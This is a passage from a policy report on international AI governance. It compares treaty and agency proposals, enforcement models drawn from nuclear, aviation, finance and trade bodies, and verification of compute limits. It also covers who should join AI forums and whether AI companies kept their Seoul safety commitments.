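| Proposed by | Institution | What it would do | Whom it would bind | What would trigger action |
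|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Commission on Frontier AI | Assess benefits and risks, as the UN's climate panel does for the climate | Nobody | Nothing; it would only report |
| Ho and colleagues | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they do | States that join | A state's failure to meet the standards |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Those who accept its terms | A request for access |
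| Ho and colleagues | AI Safety Project | Pool researchers, chips and models for safety research, as CERN does for physics | Nobody outside the project | Nothing; it would do research |
| Belfield | National rules based on computing power | Make developers report and assess their largest training runs | Companies in that country | A run above a set size |
| Belfield | International AI Agency | Set common standards, monitor them and share AI's benefits | Member states and, through them, developers | A failure that monitors or auditors find |
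| Belfield | Secure Chips Agreement | Stop exports of the most advanced chips to states that fail the Agency's standards | States that make or buy the chips | The finding that a state has failed |
| Belfield | US-led allied project | Build the largest models jointly, under heavy security | The allies and companies that join | The partners' decision to begin a run |

The Governance Organization is the only institutional model Ho and colleagues describe that could hold states to their commitments. The UN Panel and the Safety Report already do much of the Commission's work. The Safety Project might draw researchers away from the companies that most need them, and the Collaborative would have to share powerful AI without spreading its dangerous uses. But the Governance Organization would need many governments to agree on a standard, which takes a long time, and by then the AI models they had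 in mind may be out of date and widely available. Ho and colleagues suggest attracting members by making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on joining.

Under Belfield's design, each state would regulate its own developers and the Agency would check that it did. A state that failed to do so would lose access to the most advanced chips until it complied. These make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls would not affect ordinary electronics. Hoarding advanced chips wouldn't protect a state for long, because new generations replace them quickly.

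This plan has a weaker foundation than it did in September 2024, when Belfield finished his paper. He could cite American reporting rules for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order behind those rules in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 relies on voluntary access and uses a model's hacking skill as a criterion instead of its size. Belfield did expect the whole structure to take years or decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on which he bases his AI agency, was founded in 1957 but had no model agreement for its inspections until the early 1970s.

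### A convention with four tiers of risk

Cass-Beggs and colleagues follow the example of the UN's climate treaty. Governments would first sign a framework convention with little in it beyond shared aims and principles. They would then negotiate separate protocols, so that a quarrel over how to share the profits of AI need not hold up action on catastrophic risks. A safety protocol would come first. It would sort AI systems, including planned ones, into four tiers:

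1. Negligible risk to global safety: no common rules.
2. Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
3. Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
4. Unacceptable risk: nobody may build it until adequate controls exist.

Five bodies would run the scheme. A council would make the political decisions, such as where to set the thresholds and when to apply sanctions. A scientific commission would estimate risks, while an agency would write standards, monitor states and recommend penalties. The joint laboratory would handle the systems in tier three, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The protocol would bind each state to stop anyone under its control from building a forbidden system and to let monitors check relevant sites. A core group of states could start the scheme, but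 the rules would eventually have to cover every country.

The scheme could adapt to good developments as well as bad ones. If safety research went well, nearly all systems would fall into the first two tiers and the laboratory would have little work.

The weak point is the estimate of risk, because the rest of the proposal depends on it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can calculate that chance from long experience with pumps and valves. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI model, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that the methods are still immature. They propose that regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate when scientists disagree. This would give developers a reason to improve the science, but a government could also lose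 its most valuable model to the joint laboratory because of an estimate its own scientists rejected. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing agreeing to that in advance.

### The one treaty that exists

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI, though for a different purpose. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

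The Council of Europe says Albania became the 21st signatory to its AI convention in June 2026. The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada have also signed, but China has not. By late October only the EU had ratified the convention, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament approved the step by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua.

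Eunews reported that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and that it takes effect about three months later. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so four more parties have to ratify, including at least three members. The only binding treaty on AI is therefore still not in force, more than two years after it opened for signature.

The convention's exemptions matter more for severe risk than its slow ratification does. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore not cover a military model, and it probably would not cover a frontier model that a company is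 still training.

The convention's duties apply fully to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the same duties and taking other suitable measures. Norway has declared it will apply the duties, the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures. The other 18 signatories have not yet declared their choice.

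Of the four tests, the convention does best on promises. The United States, one of the two main AI powers, signed it under Joe Biden, but the present administration rejects global governance of AI. The convention is not about severe risk. Its duties are real but general, and once they apply, states will report on them to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot punish anyone.

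### Inspectors and the Security Council

A stronger treaty would need a way to pressure a state that broke it. The IAEA has the most intrusive method. Its inspectors count nuclear material, check seals and cameras, and take samples that can reveal traces of uranium. If the results don't match what a state has declared, the Agency's board of 35 governments decides whether the state has broken its agreement, and can report it to the UN Security Council.

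The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, by 27 votes to 3. Inspectors had not found Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz before an exile group exposed it in 2002. The Security Council imposed sanctions that December and later tightened them. The sanctions badly hurt Iran's economy, but it went on enriching for years, until it accepted limits in a 2015 agreement that the United States abandoned in 2018. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

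Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could visit data centres and count chips. But chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and inspectors would still have to learn what the chips were computing. The veto is a larger obstacle. The United States and China, the two states that matter most, are permanent members of the Security Council, so either can block sanctions. Referring a violation to the Council might work against a third country, but it could not work against either of them.

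### Audits and airspace

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) checks governments rather than aircraft, examining whether each country's aviation authority licenses airlines and pilots properly. If it finds a serious failing, it publishes the finding, and other governments decide whether to restrict that country's airlines.

In 2015 the auditors found serious failings in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website in June, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

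An AI body could work in the same way. Belfield describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries and leave them to inspect companies. Ho and colleagues add that governments could refuse to import AI from uncertified countries. Most users of the leading American AI platforms live abroad, so this is one of the few ways other countries can put pressure on American developers. But a ban would be harder to enforce on AI than on aircraft, because anyone can download a model once its developer has released it. It also wouldn't affect models that a state builds for its own army.

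### A public list and the cost of finance

The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Experts from other countries examine a state's laws and how well it applies them. The members then decide whether to put the state on a public "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. They impose no fine, but banks respond by adding checks, and some investors stay away. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that a listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

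Pakistan was on the list from June 2018 to October 2022. To get off it, the government completed 34 agreed actions, including tightening its laws and prosecuting people who financed terrorism.

The equivalent for AI would be a list of countries that let developers train dangerous models without supervision. Chip sellers, cloud companies, insurers and lenders could then treat business there as riskier. That might deter a small state from becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", the AI version of a tax haven. This method is probably the easiest of the four to copy, because it doesn't need a treaty or inspectors inside data centres.

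It is much weaker against powerful countries. In 2016 the Task Force's assessors found that the United States failed the standard on establishing who really owns companies, yet the Task Force never put the country on its list.

### Peer review

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) review each other's trade policies at regular intervals, every three years for the largest traders. The government under review and the WTO's staff each write a report, and other members ask questions. Nobody decides whether the government has broken an agreement, and members may not use the review to enforce one. In December 2018, other members used the review of the United States to criticise its new tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States kept the tariffs and suffered only some embarrassment.

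The WTO also has a separate, stronger procedure for disputes, in which a panel decides and the winner may raise its own tariffs in return. However, the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A losing government can now appeal to a court that doesn't function, which usually leaves the dispute unresolved.

Governments could begin peer review of AI almost immediately, for instance by questioning each other at the UN Dialogue about how they supervise their developers. This would not require them to open laboratories or reveal secrets. The reviews would show which governments have no rules, but would not restrain a government that didn't mind others knowing it had none.

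Thailand gave way because it needed foreign airports, and Pakistan because it needed foreign banks. In AI, most countries depend on American chips and many on American or Chinese models, so similar pressure could work on them. It would work far less well on the United States and China. China already faces limits on the chips it can buy, so the threat of further limits has less force, although an offer to lift the existing ones might tempt it. The companies that could cut off American developers are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which all rely on the United States for their defence.

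In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its soil, so it and the United States checked each other's missiles with satellites and intelligence. The same approach might work for part of an agreement on AI.

### A limit on very large training runs

Suppose the United States, China and other countries agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without approval. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or about 3 × 10²¹ in three months. A run at the limit would therefore occupy more than 300,000 of these chips for that long and draw several hundred megawatts. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but the site would still be large enough to see by satellite.

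A satellite can't tell what the chips inside are doing, so an agency would need other checks. Belfield describes several:

- Ownership: a registry could record every sale of an advanced chip. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start one.
- Location: the agency could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. If someone had moved the chip far away, the answer would arrive late.
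- Use: the agency could send coded tasks to chips chosen at random. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a run that nobody had reported. The agency would learn only that the chip was in use, not what it was computing.
- Tampering: inspectors could examine a random sample of chips to see whether anyone had interfered with these features.

Chipmakers could go further and build chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive permission from outside. But many of these methods need more research, and older chips already in data centres lack the features that some of the methods require.

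A state that wanted to evade the limit could smuggle chips or make its own. Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that China was years, if not decades, from making such chips independently, but a treaty would give states more reason to try both. A state could also claim that a training run was ordinary use of existing models, or spread the work over several smaller sites. It could use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, but the run in the example would then take two and a half years, and the model might be outdated by the end. A state could also avoid the training run by stealing a finished model.

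The checks would probably catch a state that tried to train a record-breaking model quickly and in one place, but they would be much less likely to catch one that was willing to take longer.

Technical progress could defeat the limit without anyone cheating. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. As methods improve, a developer could legally match the forbidden model with far fewer than 10²⁷ operations. Belfield wants such thresholds to rise over time so that they affect only the few largest runs. That keeps the burden on industry low, but it would also exempt models as capable as the ones that originally worried governments. To keep those models under control, someone would need the authority to lower the limit, and each reduction would bring more developers under it.

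### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison's many critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, and that software is harder to find and count than uranium. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond. Governments built the nuclear regime after seeing what a nuclear bomb did to Hiroshima, but they still disagree about the risks of AI. Some critics add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

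Belfield's best reply is that training a frontier model is a physical process, even though the result is a file. He estimates that by 2030 the largest run could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Chip suppliers are also easier to watch than nuclear suppliers, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Baker, one of the writers Hatz reviewed, similarly argues that inspectors who concentrated on hardware might face problems no harder than those that nuclear inspectors have solved. This answers the objection about software for training but not for use, since anyone who steals a finished model can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

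Belfield expected government tests of new models to supply the evidence still needed to reach agreement about risk. Two years later, there is much more evidence and governments name many of the same dangers, but they are not much closer to accepting a limit. He also defends the IAEA, to which 178 of the UN's 193 members belong, as a success.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison can show what is likely to fail. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Boudreaux, writing in the same review, concludes that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

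Belfield thinks the most likely version of his International AI Agency would consist of American allies without China, and would use control of the chip supply to enforce its standards. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based organisation, calls for a system centred on the UN and attributes export controls to a "zero-sum game mindset". Belfield replies that the chip controls already exist and are likely to stay, and that his agreement would at least offer China a way to have them loosened. That is a fair point, but China would still have to meet standards written by its main rival.

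The Non-Proliferation Treaty fared better than the Baruch Plan. According to Boudreaux, it became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. He doubts that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Washington and Beijing might not need to settle that first, because they could start with a danger neither wants to see spread, such as models that help terrorists make pathogens, and leave their rivalry for later. Smaller countries would object, as many did to the nuclear treaty, that the rules allow some states a technology and deny it to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, would try to meet that complaint by allowing some spread of advanced AI and sharing its benefits.

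In a history that Hatz summarises, Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. The atomic bomb had made these proposals possible, and the Cold War ended most of them within a few years. An AI disaster might open a similar period, probably just as short. Governments would then have little time to invent a chip registry or train inspectors, so even people who think no treaty could pass today have reason to test both now.

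## Who should take part, and who should run the forum

Someone has to decide which governments and companies to invite before anyone can test a chip registry or train inspectors. A wide membership includes the countries that would have to enforce any rules, but a small group of frontier developers and their governments might agree sooner and on harder subjects.

The UN wants a wide membership. Its announcement of the first UN Dialogue, which the South African site IT-Online reprinted, promised developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes" instead of a place as observers. *The AI Summit Series*, from the British research centre GovAI, makes part of the case against wide membership. It argues that as a summit series covers more topics, hosts find it harder to build on each other's work, especially if they have little money, and the growing number of declarations becomes difficult to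 track. This argument is about topics, but more participants usually bring more topics because each government wants its own concerns on the agenda.

### A forum without China, or without the United States

According to the UN Panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Suppose that every government fully controlled the machines in its own country, and that everyone except the countries named below joined a forum:

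- Without China, the forum would cover at most 85% of the computing power.
- Without the United States, it would cover at most 25%.
- Without either, it would cover at most 10%.

The two governments meeting alone would cover 90%, and the other 191 UN members could add only ten percentage points. On the same measure, the G7 covers between 75% and 85%, and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization between 15% and 25%. Counting models instead of computers gives a similar result. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to an account of the Panel's report in The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates.

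A forum without China might delay a dangerous model, but it probably couldn't prevent one, even if it covered 85% of computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. If the combined power of all 500 machines grew at that pace, it would have been about 15% of its present size two years ago. Chinese developers outside the forum would then have about as much computing power as the whole world had two years earlier, which was enough to train that year's frontier models.

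The percentages also leave out a lot. They assign computers to countries, but companies own most AI supercomputers, and a company can rent capacity abroad. The Netherlands and Taiwan have small shares, but their firms could halt the supply of advanced chips. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so someone could misuse a model in a country with almost no computing power. And the figures do not count the people AI affects, most of whom live outside the two leading countries.

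A forum meant to limit AI training therefore needs both powers, and adding other countries does little to help. But if the aim is for police to notice a plot or hospitals to report an outbreak, the forum needs many of the countries that hardly appear in the figures.

### What the UN asked, and whom it heard from

The consultation before the first UN Dialogue suggests what a wider membership would bring to the agenda. The co-chairs asked for contributions in a letter of 18 March 2026, according to *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a reply from South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. The United Nations counted 1,532 separate submissions. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

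Respondents could tick up to four themes but did not rank them. The form listed themes from the resolution that set up the Dialogue, such as capacity-building, human rights, open-source software and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". It asked which were priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", according to the OECD (2026), which reproduced the question in its submission. The UN presumably worked out the order by counting the ticks from each group.

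The UN's announcement gave the order of the themes without the numbers, so if respondents could tick more than one theme, the difference between governments and the others could be large or tiny. Suppose 100 governments replied, and 90 ticked capacity-building and 88 ticked safety. Capacity-building would come first, even though most had ticked both. The wording matters too, because a government might think safety more important and still tick the theme on which its own ministry could act. Respondents also chose to take part, so the result leaves out organisations that didn't have time to fill in the form.

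Even with those cautions, the result suggests that inviting more governments probably shifts a forum's focus towards access and skills. Also inviting companies, researchers and campaign groups may shift it back towards safety, though not necessarily towards severe risk, since the form's safety theme also covered many other topics.

Some of these groups did raise severe risk. After the Geneva meeting, five coalitions of civil society organisations published their recommendations in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the co-chairs' summary to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The co-chairs' four areas of agreement do not include severe risk.

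But the coalitions also asked for action on energy use, mining, gender, liability, working conditions and AI in schools. There is a good reason for each request, but together they would take far more time than the Dialogue's two days a year. GovAI's researchers would see this as the problem they warned about.

Attending did not give these groups much influence either. In April, six organisations had asked for direct exchanges between governments and others instead of one-way speeches, according to Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026). After the meeting, the five coalitions reported that such opportunities had been limited, and that women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation. They asked for help with visas, particularly for people from the global South, and for at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. Participants in a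 related discussion, described in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, wanted to know more about how the organisers shape the agenda. Even when a forum is formally open to everyone, most of the speakers can still be people who are able to afford the journey and get a visa.

### Seats for companies

Company executives gained access more easily. France invited the heads of AI firms to a working lunch with G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The guests came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, Salesforce and several start-ups, and the subjects were regulation, networks and AI infrastructure.

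The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched two weeks later, gives executives a permanent place. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere, Google and Qualcomm. It is modeled on an earlier UN commission on broadband.

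Governments have good reasons to want the chief executives of AI laboratories present. Before a release, often only the developer knows what a model can do or what went wrong in testing. At the Brookings discussion in July, participants complained that outsiders see little of how laboratories reduce risks internally, beyond what the laboratories publish. A chief executive can answer questions about these practices on the spot and promise to change them.

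The companies gain from these meetings too. A developer at lunch with seven heads of government can argue for lighter rules and more electricity for its data centres. The Commission includes Nvidia and Qualcomm, which sell chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services, alongside presidents and prime ministers whose countries may buy both. These companies are unlikely to advise a government to buy less, though connecting poor countries, the Commission's first priority, is still worth doing.

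Companies seem to have been given seats at the G7's Évian summit without having to do much in return. Meta had a place, although it had neither filed a report under the G7's own Hiroshima process nor pledged to. A meeting with heads of government is one of the few things a forum can offer that a very rich company can't buy elsewhere, so the G7 could have asked every company it invited to file a report first.

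Tanner and colleagues mention no rules on conflicts of interest for either the lunch or the Commission. A minimal rule would require executives to declare publicly what their companies sell to the governments present and what they want from those governments. Brookings does something similar on a small scale by naming its technology-company donors at the end of the article. A stricter rule would let companies present evidence and answer questions, then require them to leave while governments settle the text.

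In its submission to the UN, the CCIA (2026), a Washington-based trade association for technology firms, asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". Equal footing makes sense when engineers are working out how to run a test. It is much harder to justify when the forum is discussing how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to withhold it, because companies would be voting on limits for their own products.

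### What open participation achieved for the internet

Companies and campaigners have had a formal part in governing the internet for more than twenty years, with mixed results.

The UN's Internet Governance Forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. Anyone can register, and officials, engineers, companies and campaigners speak on the same panels. The Forum can't make decisions, so no government had much to fear from it, and this helped it survive. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made it permanent. People in well over a hundred countries and regions have set up their own versions. But a UN working group was already asking for more tangible results in 2012, and it is still hard to name a rule that a government or company adopted because of the Forum.

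This record suggests that the UN Dialogue, which also cannot make decisions, could last for decades and build a community of people who know each other, yet restrain no one. The five civil society coalitions want the co-chairs of the Dialogue's New York session to attend the older body's next meeting, which falls between the Dialogue's two sessions, and consult people there on the agenda.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit organisation, does have power. It coordinates the central list of internet domain names. Companies, engineers and internet users develop its policies, while governments advise it through a committee. In 2014 the US government offered to give up its supervision of the list, on condition that no government or group of governments took its place. The participants needed about two years to agree on a plan, and US supervision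 ended in October 2016. Few powerful governments have handed over such a role, and the US government did so because it trusted an open body more than a purely governmental one.

Despite its openness, ICANN still favoured the industry. In 2019 it lifted the limit on prices for addresses ending in .org, which many charities use, even though most of the more than 3,000 public comments it had received opposed the change. ICANN gets most of its income from the companies that sell domain names, so critics had reason to doubt that it had weighed those comments fairly. It does require people who work on its policies for such names to publish a statement of their interests, and the AI for Good Commission could copy this rule at almost no cost.

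ICANN's participants also have a reason to agree that AI developers lack. If two rival organisations kept separate lists, the same web address could lead to different sites, and everyone would lose. An AI model works just as well if its developer ignores every forum. Open participation may therefore produce good ideas about AI but not the agreement it produced about domain names.

### A core group inside a larger summit

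Velasco and colleagues propose dividing each AI summit in two to try to combine the advantages of a small forum and a large one. A core group of governments, with the leading AI companies, would negotiate on the risks and rules of frontier AI. A wider meeting, including countries that the host invites, would discuss how advanced AI could serve the public and how it would affect society.

They have three reasons for this. A small group is more likely to reach agreements that require something of its members. Reserving one part for frontier AI would keep out the broader disputes that larger meetings attract. The wider meeting would give other countries a voice, so that the summits did not look like "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world", a criticism they say such clubs often face. They would focus any political declaration on the core group's subject, so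 that leaders put their effort there.

They propose four possible criteria for joining the core group: a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over frontier developers, its concentration of talent, and the rules it has or is developing. On that basis they suggest sixteen possible members:

- the United States and Canada
- China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia
- Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the EU
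- the United Arab Emirates

The list includes both AI powers, which is its great strength. Unlike at Bletchley, China would be in the smaller group from the start.

The rest of the list is harder to defend. It has seven European members and none from Africa or Latin America. Thirteen of the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, would lose their place in the talks on severe risk and get one in the talks on benefits. Computing power doesn't explain the selection, since fourteen of the sixteen members together have no more than 10% of it. Spain and Italy presumably qualify because they have rules or expertise. If so, other countries could reasonably ask what rules they would have to pass to get in, and the plan would be fairer if the core group published an answer. Velasco and colleagues do say the group should review its criteria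 periodically.

The design also assumes that outsiders care mainly about benefits. The UN consultation supports this for governments, though perhaps only by a small margin, but not for researchers and campaigners. Many of them chose safety, and they would be in the part of the summit that discusses something else. One remedy would be to let the wider meeting question the core group about severe risk before the core group agrees on a text.

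Velasco and colleagues also leave the status of companies unsettled. They propose adding the leading AI laboratories to the core group in one place and making them observers in another. Observer status makes more sense given the laboratories' conflict of interest.

### Choosing hosts, staff and dates

Velasco and colleagues also compared ways of running the summits. The table sets their choices beside what had happened by late 2026.

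| Decision | Options | Their choice | What the summits did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; turns by region; joint hosts | Regions take turns, and core-group countries in the region bid two years ahead | Partly followed: hosts are known through 2028 |
| Secretariat | The host's own staff; a small lasting team; a permanent independent office | A small team that stays from one summit to the next, beside the host's staff | Not followed: arrangements are still improvised |
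| Participants | The host decides; fixed membership; a core group plus guests; everyone | A core group for frontier AI and a wider meeting | Not followed |
| Agenda | The host decides; parallel working groups; three successive hosts plan together; a steering committee | Three hosts plan together, with a committee of core members | Not followed: each host decides |
| Frequency | Yearly, with online meetings or working groups between; about every six months; yearly, with one interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting for the core group | Partly followed: roughly yearly, without the interim meeting |

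Competitive bidding shows which countries have the money and the will to host, but it favours rich ones, so the proposal would combine it with regional rotation. The proposal also favours neutral venues that both AI powers will visit. Switzerland suits that purpose very well, but only core members could bid, and it isn't on the proposed list. These rules would therefore exclude Geneva as the venue for the 2027 summit. Neither Africa nor Latin America could host unless a country from that region joined the core group.

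The choice of staff depends on how much structure governments will accept. A permanent office would keep records and check whether governments and companies had kept their promises. But setting one up takes long negotiations, and whoever hosts it gains influence. For example, the OECD has the experience, but China is not a member and might not trust it. Countries usually sign an agreement first, then create an organisation whose staff arrange the meetings. The AI summits began with the meetings, so any permanent office would have to grow out of them. A small permanent team is a cautious first step, but it would still need steady funding, which the Global Partnership on AI never had.

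Velasco and colleagues propose setting the agenda as the EU Council does, where three successive chairs agree on a shared 18-month programme. The previous, current and next summit hosts would do the same, guided by a plan covering several years. This might have slowed the drift away from safety after Seoul, but it could not have stopped it, because under the proposal each host keeps the final say over what its own summit produces. France, for example, could have followed the shared programme in its meetings and still published a statement that barely mentioned severe risk.

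The interim meeting may be their most useful idea. The first two summits were six months apart, which left little time to carry out promises or prepare new ones, while yearly meetings can be too infrequent to keep up with AI. A smaller technical meeting between summits would review the latest science and check progress on earlier promises. It would not need heads of government, so it would cost less and attract less political theatre. The testing institutes already meet in this way, but without China.

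In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues, a partly different group of authors, reviewed progress in an update to the memo. They found that the summits still had informal governance, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. They repeated the call for the two-part design, lasting staff, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings. The summits had followed the advice that required least of the hosts, which was to plan the dates further ahead. Sharing control of the agenda is harder for a government because it means giving up the main attraction of being host.

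The memo's request for regular contact with the UN is another partial success, because pairing the Geneva summit with AI for Good should provide it. The pairing will also save small delegations a trip, though it may make the summit even broader.

Velasco and colleagues concede that political will matters more than any particular structure. Past summits support this. Those in Britain and South Korea produced results without permanent staff or agreed rules, and a secretariat could not have made the United States sign the Paris summit's statement.

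### What would settle the dispute

The four summits held so far can't show whether a wide membership weakens a forum, because the hosts, the guest lists and the American president all changed within a few years. The hosts of the Paris and New Delhi summits could provide better evidence by publishing successive drafts of their declarations with each government's objections, which would show who kept severe risk out of the final texts. If it was the United States or the host, a small core group would have had the same trouble, since both would belong to it. The case for a small group would be much stronger if dozens of governments without AI industries had insisted on other subjects.

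The UN could help by publishing how many respondents in each group ticked each theme. A two-point gap between safety and capacity-building would mean that governments can discuss both, but a forty-point gap would suggest that they want different forums.

Researchers could also test the claim that countries enforce rules they helped to write. They could compare the thirteen Bletchley countries outside the proposed core group with similar countries that Britain did not invite, and see which have done more about severe risk since 2023. The comparison would be rough, because Britain probably invited governments that were already interested.

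Two large meetings in 2027 will provide a more direct test. The UN Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, and the Geneva summit follows seven weeks later. If Washington and Beijing both endorse a specific promise on severe risk at either meeting, with a hundred other governments present, it will be hard to argue that such promises require a small group. If neither meeting produces such a promise but direct talks between the two powers do, Velasco and colleagues' core group will look like the better design. If the direct talks fail too, the obstacle is probably something other than the number of participants.

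## Whether companies keep the promises they make at forums

The companies that build frontier models have to carry out much of what forums agree on. The Seoul commitments are the best test so far of whether they do, because the companies promised something fairly specific by a fixed date, which passed almost two years ago.

### What the Seoul commitments require

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in full, each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds and to give examples of situations that would cross them. Each company agreed to assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to check how close each model is to a threshold and add safeguards where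 needed. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable if a model could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. It tests each new model for this ability. If a model has it, the company might add filters that block such requests, then hire people to try to get past them. If these people keep getting past the filters, the company has to hold the model back.

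Companies choose their own thresholds. They are supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but no government has to approve the thresholds. Two companies can therefore make the same promise but stop at very different levels of danger.

The commitments also allow exceptions. A company may keep information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets, though it should still share the details with trusted actors. Companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may also "evolve" so long as they explain the change publicly. Because the promise to hold back a dangerous model is in paragraph IV, this provision, read literally, lets a company drop even that promise without breaking the commitments, provided it publishes its reasons.

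### Who has published a safety framework

The easiest promise to check is that each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table sorts the 20 signatories by their status in a December 2025 copy of that list.

| Status in December 2025 | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
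|---|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| No framework (6) | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| Another kind of document (2) | IBM, Samsung | None |

IBM had summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework for severe risks, but none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai) had done so.

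Some of the gaps matter less than others. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind can argue that it has little to report. Inflection AI, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. That argument is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu.ai, which still develop large general-purpose models.

Both still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers. Seven of the nine had signed in Seoul, and the other five signatories had all published frameworks. The Index does not cover the other four companies on METR's list of those without a framework. At least two of the 20 signatories were therefore about 16 months late. Some companies do publish late, though. In an older copy of METR's list, Nvidia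 had no framework and xAI had only a draft.

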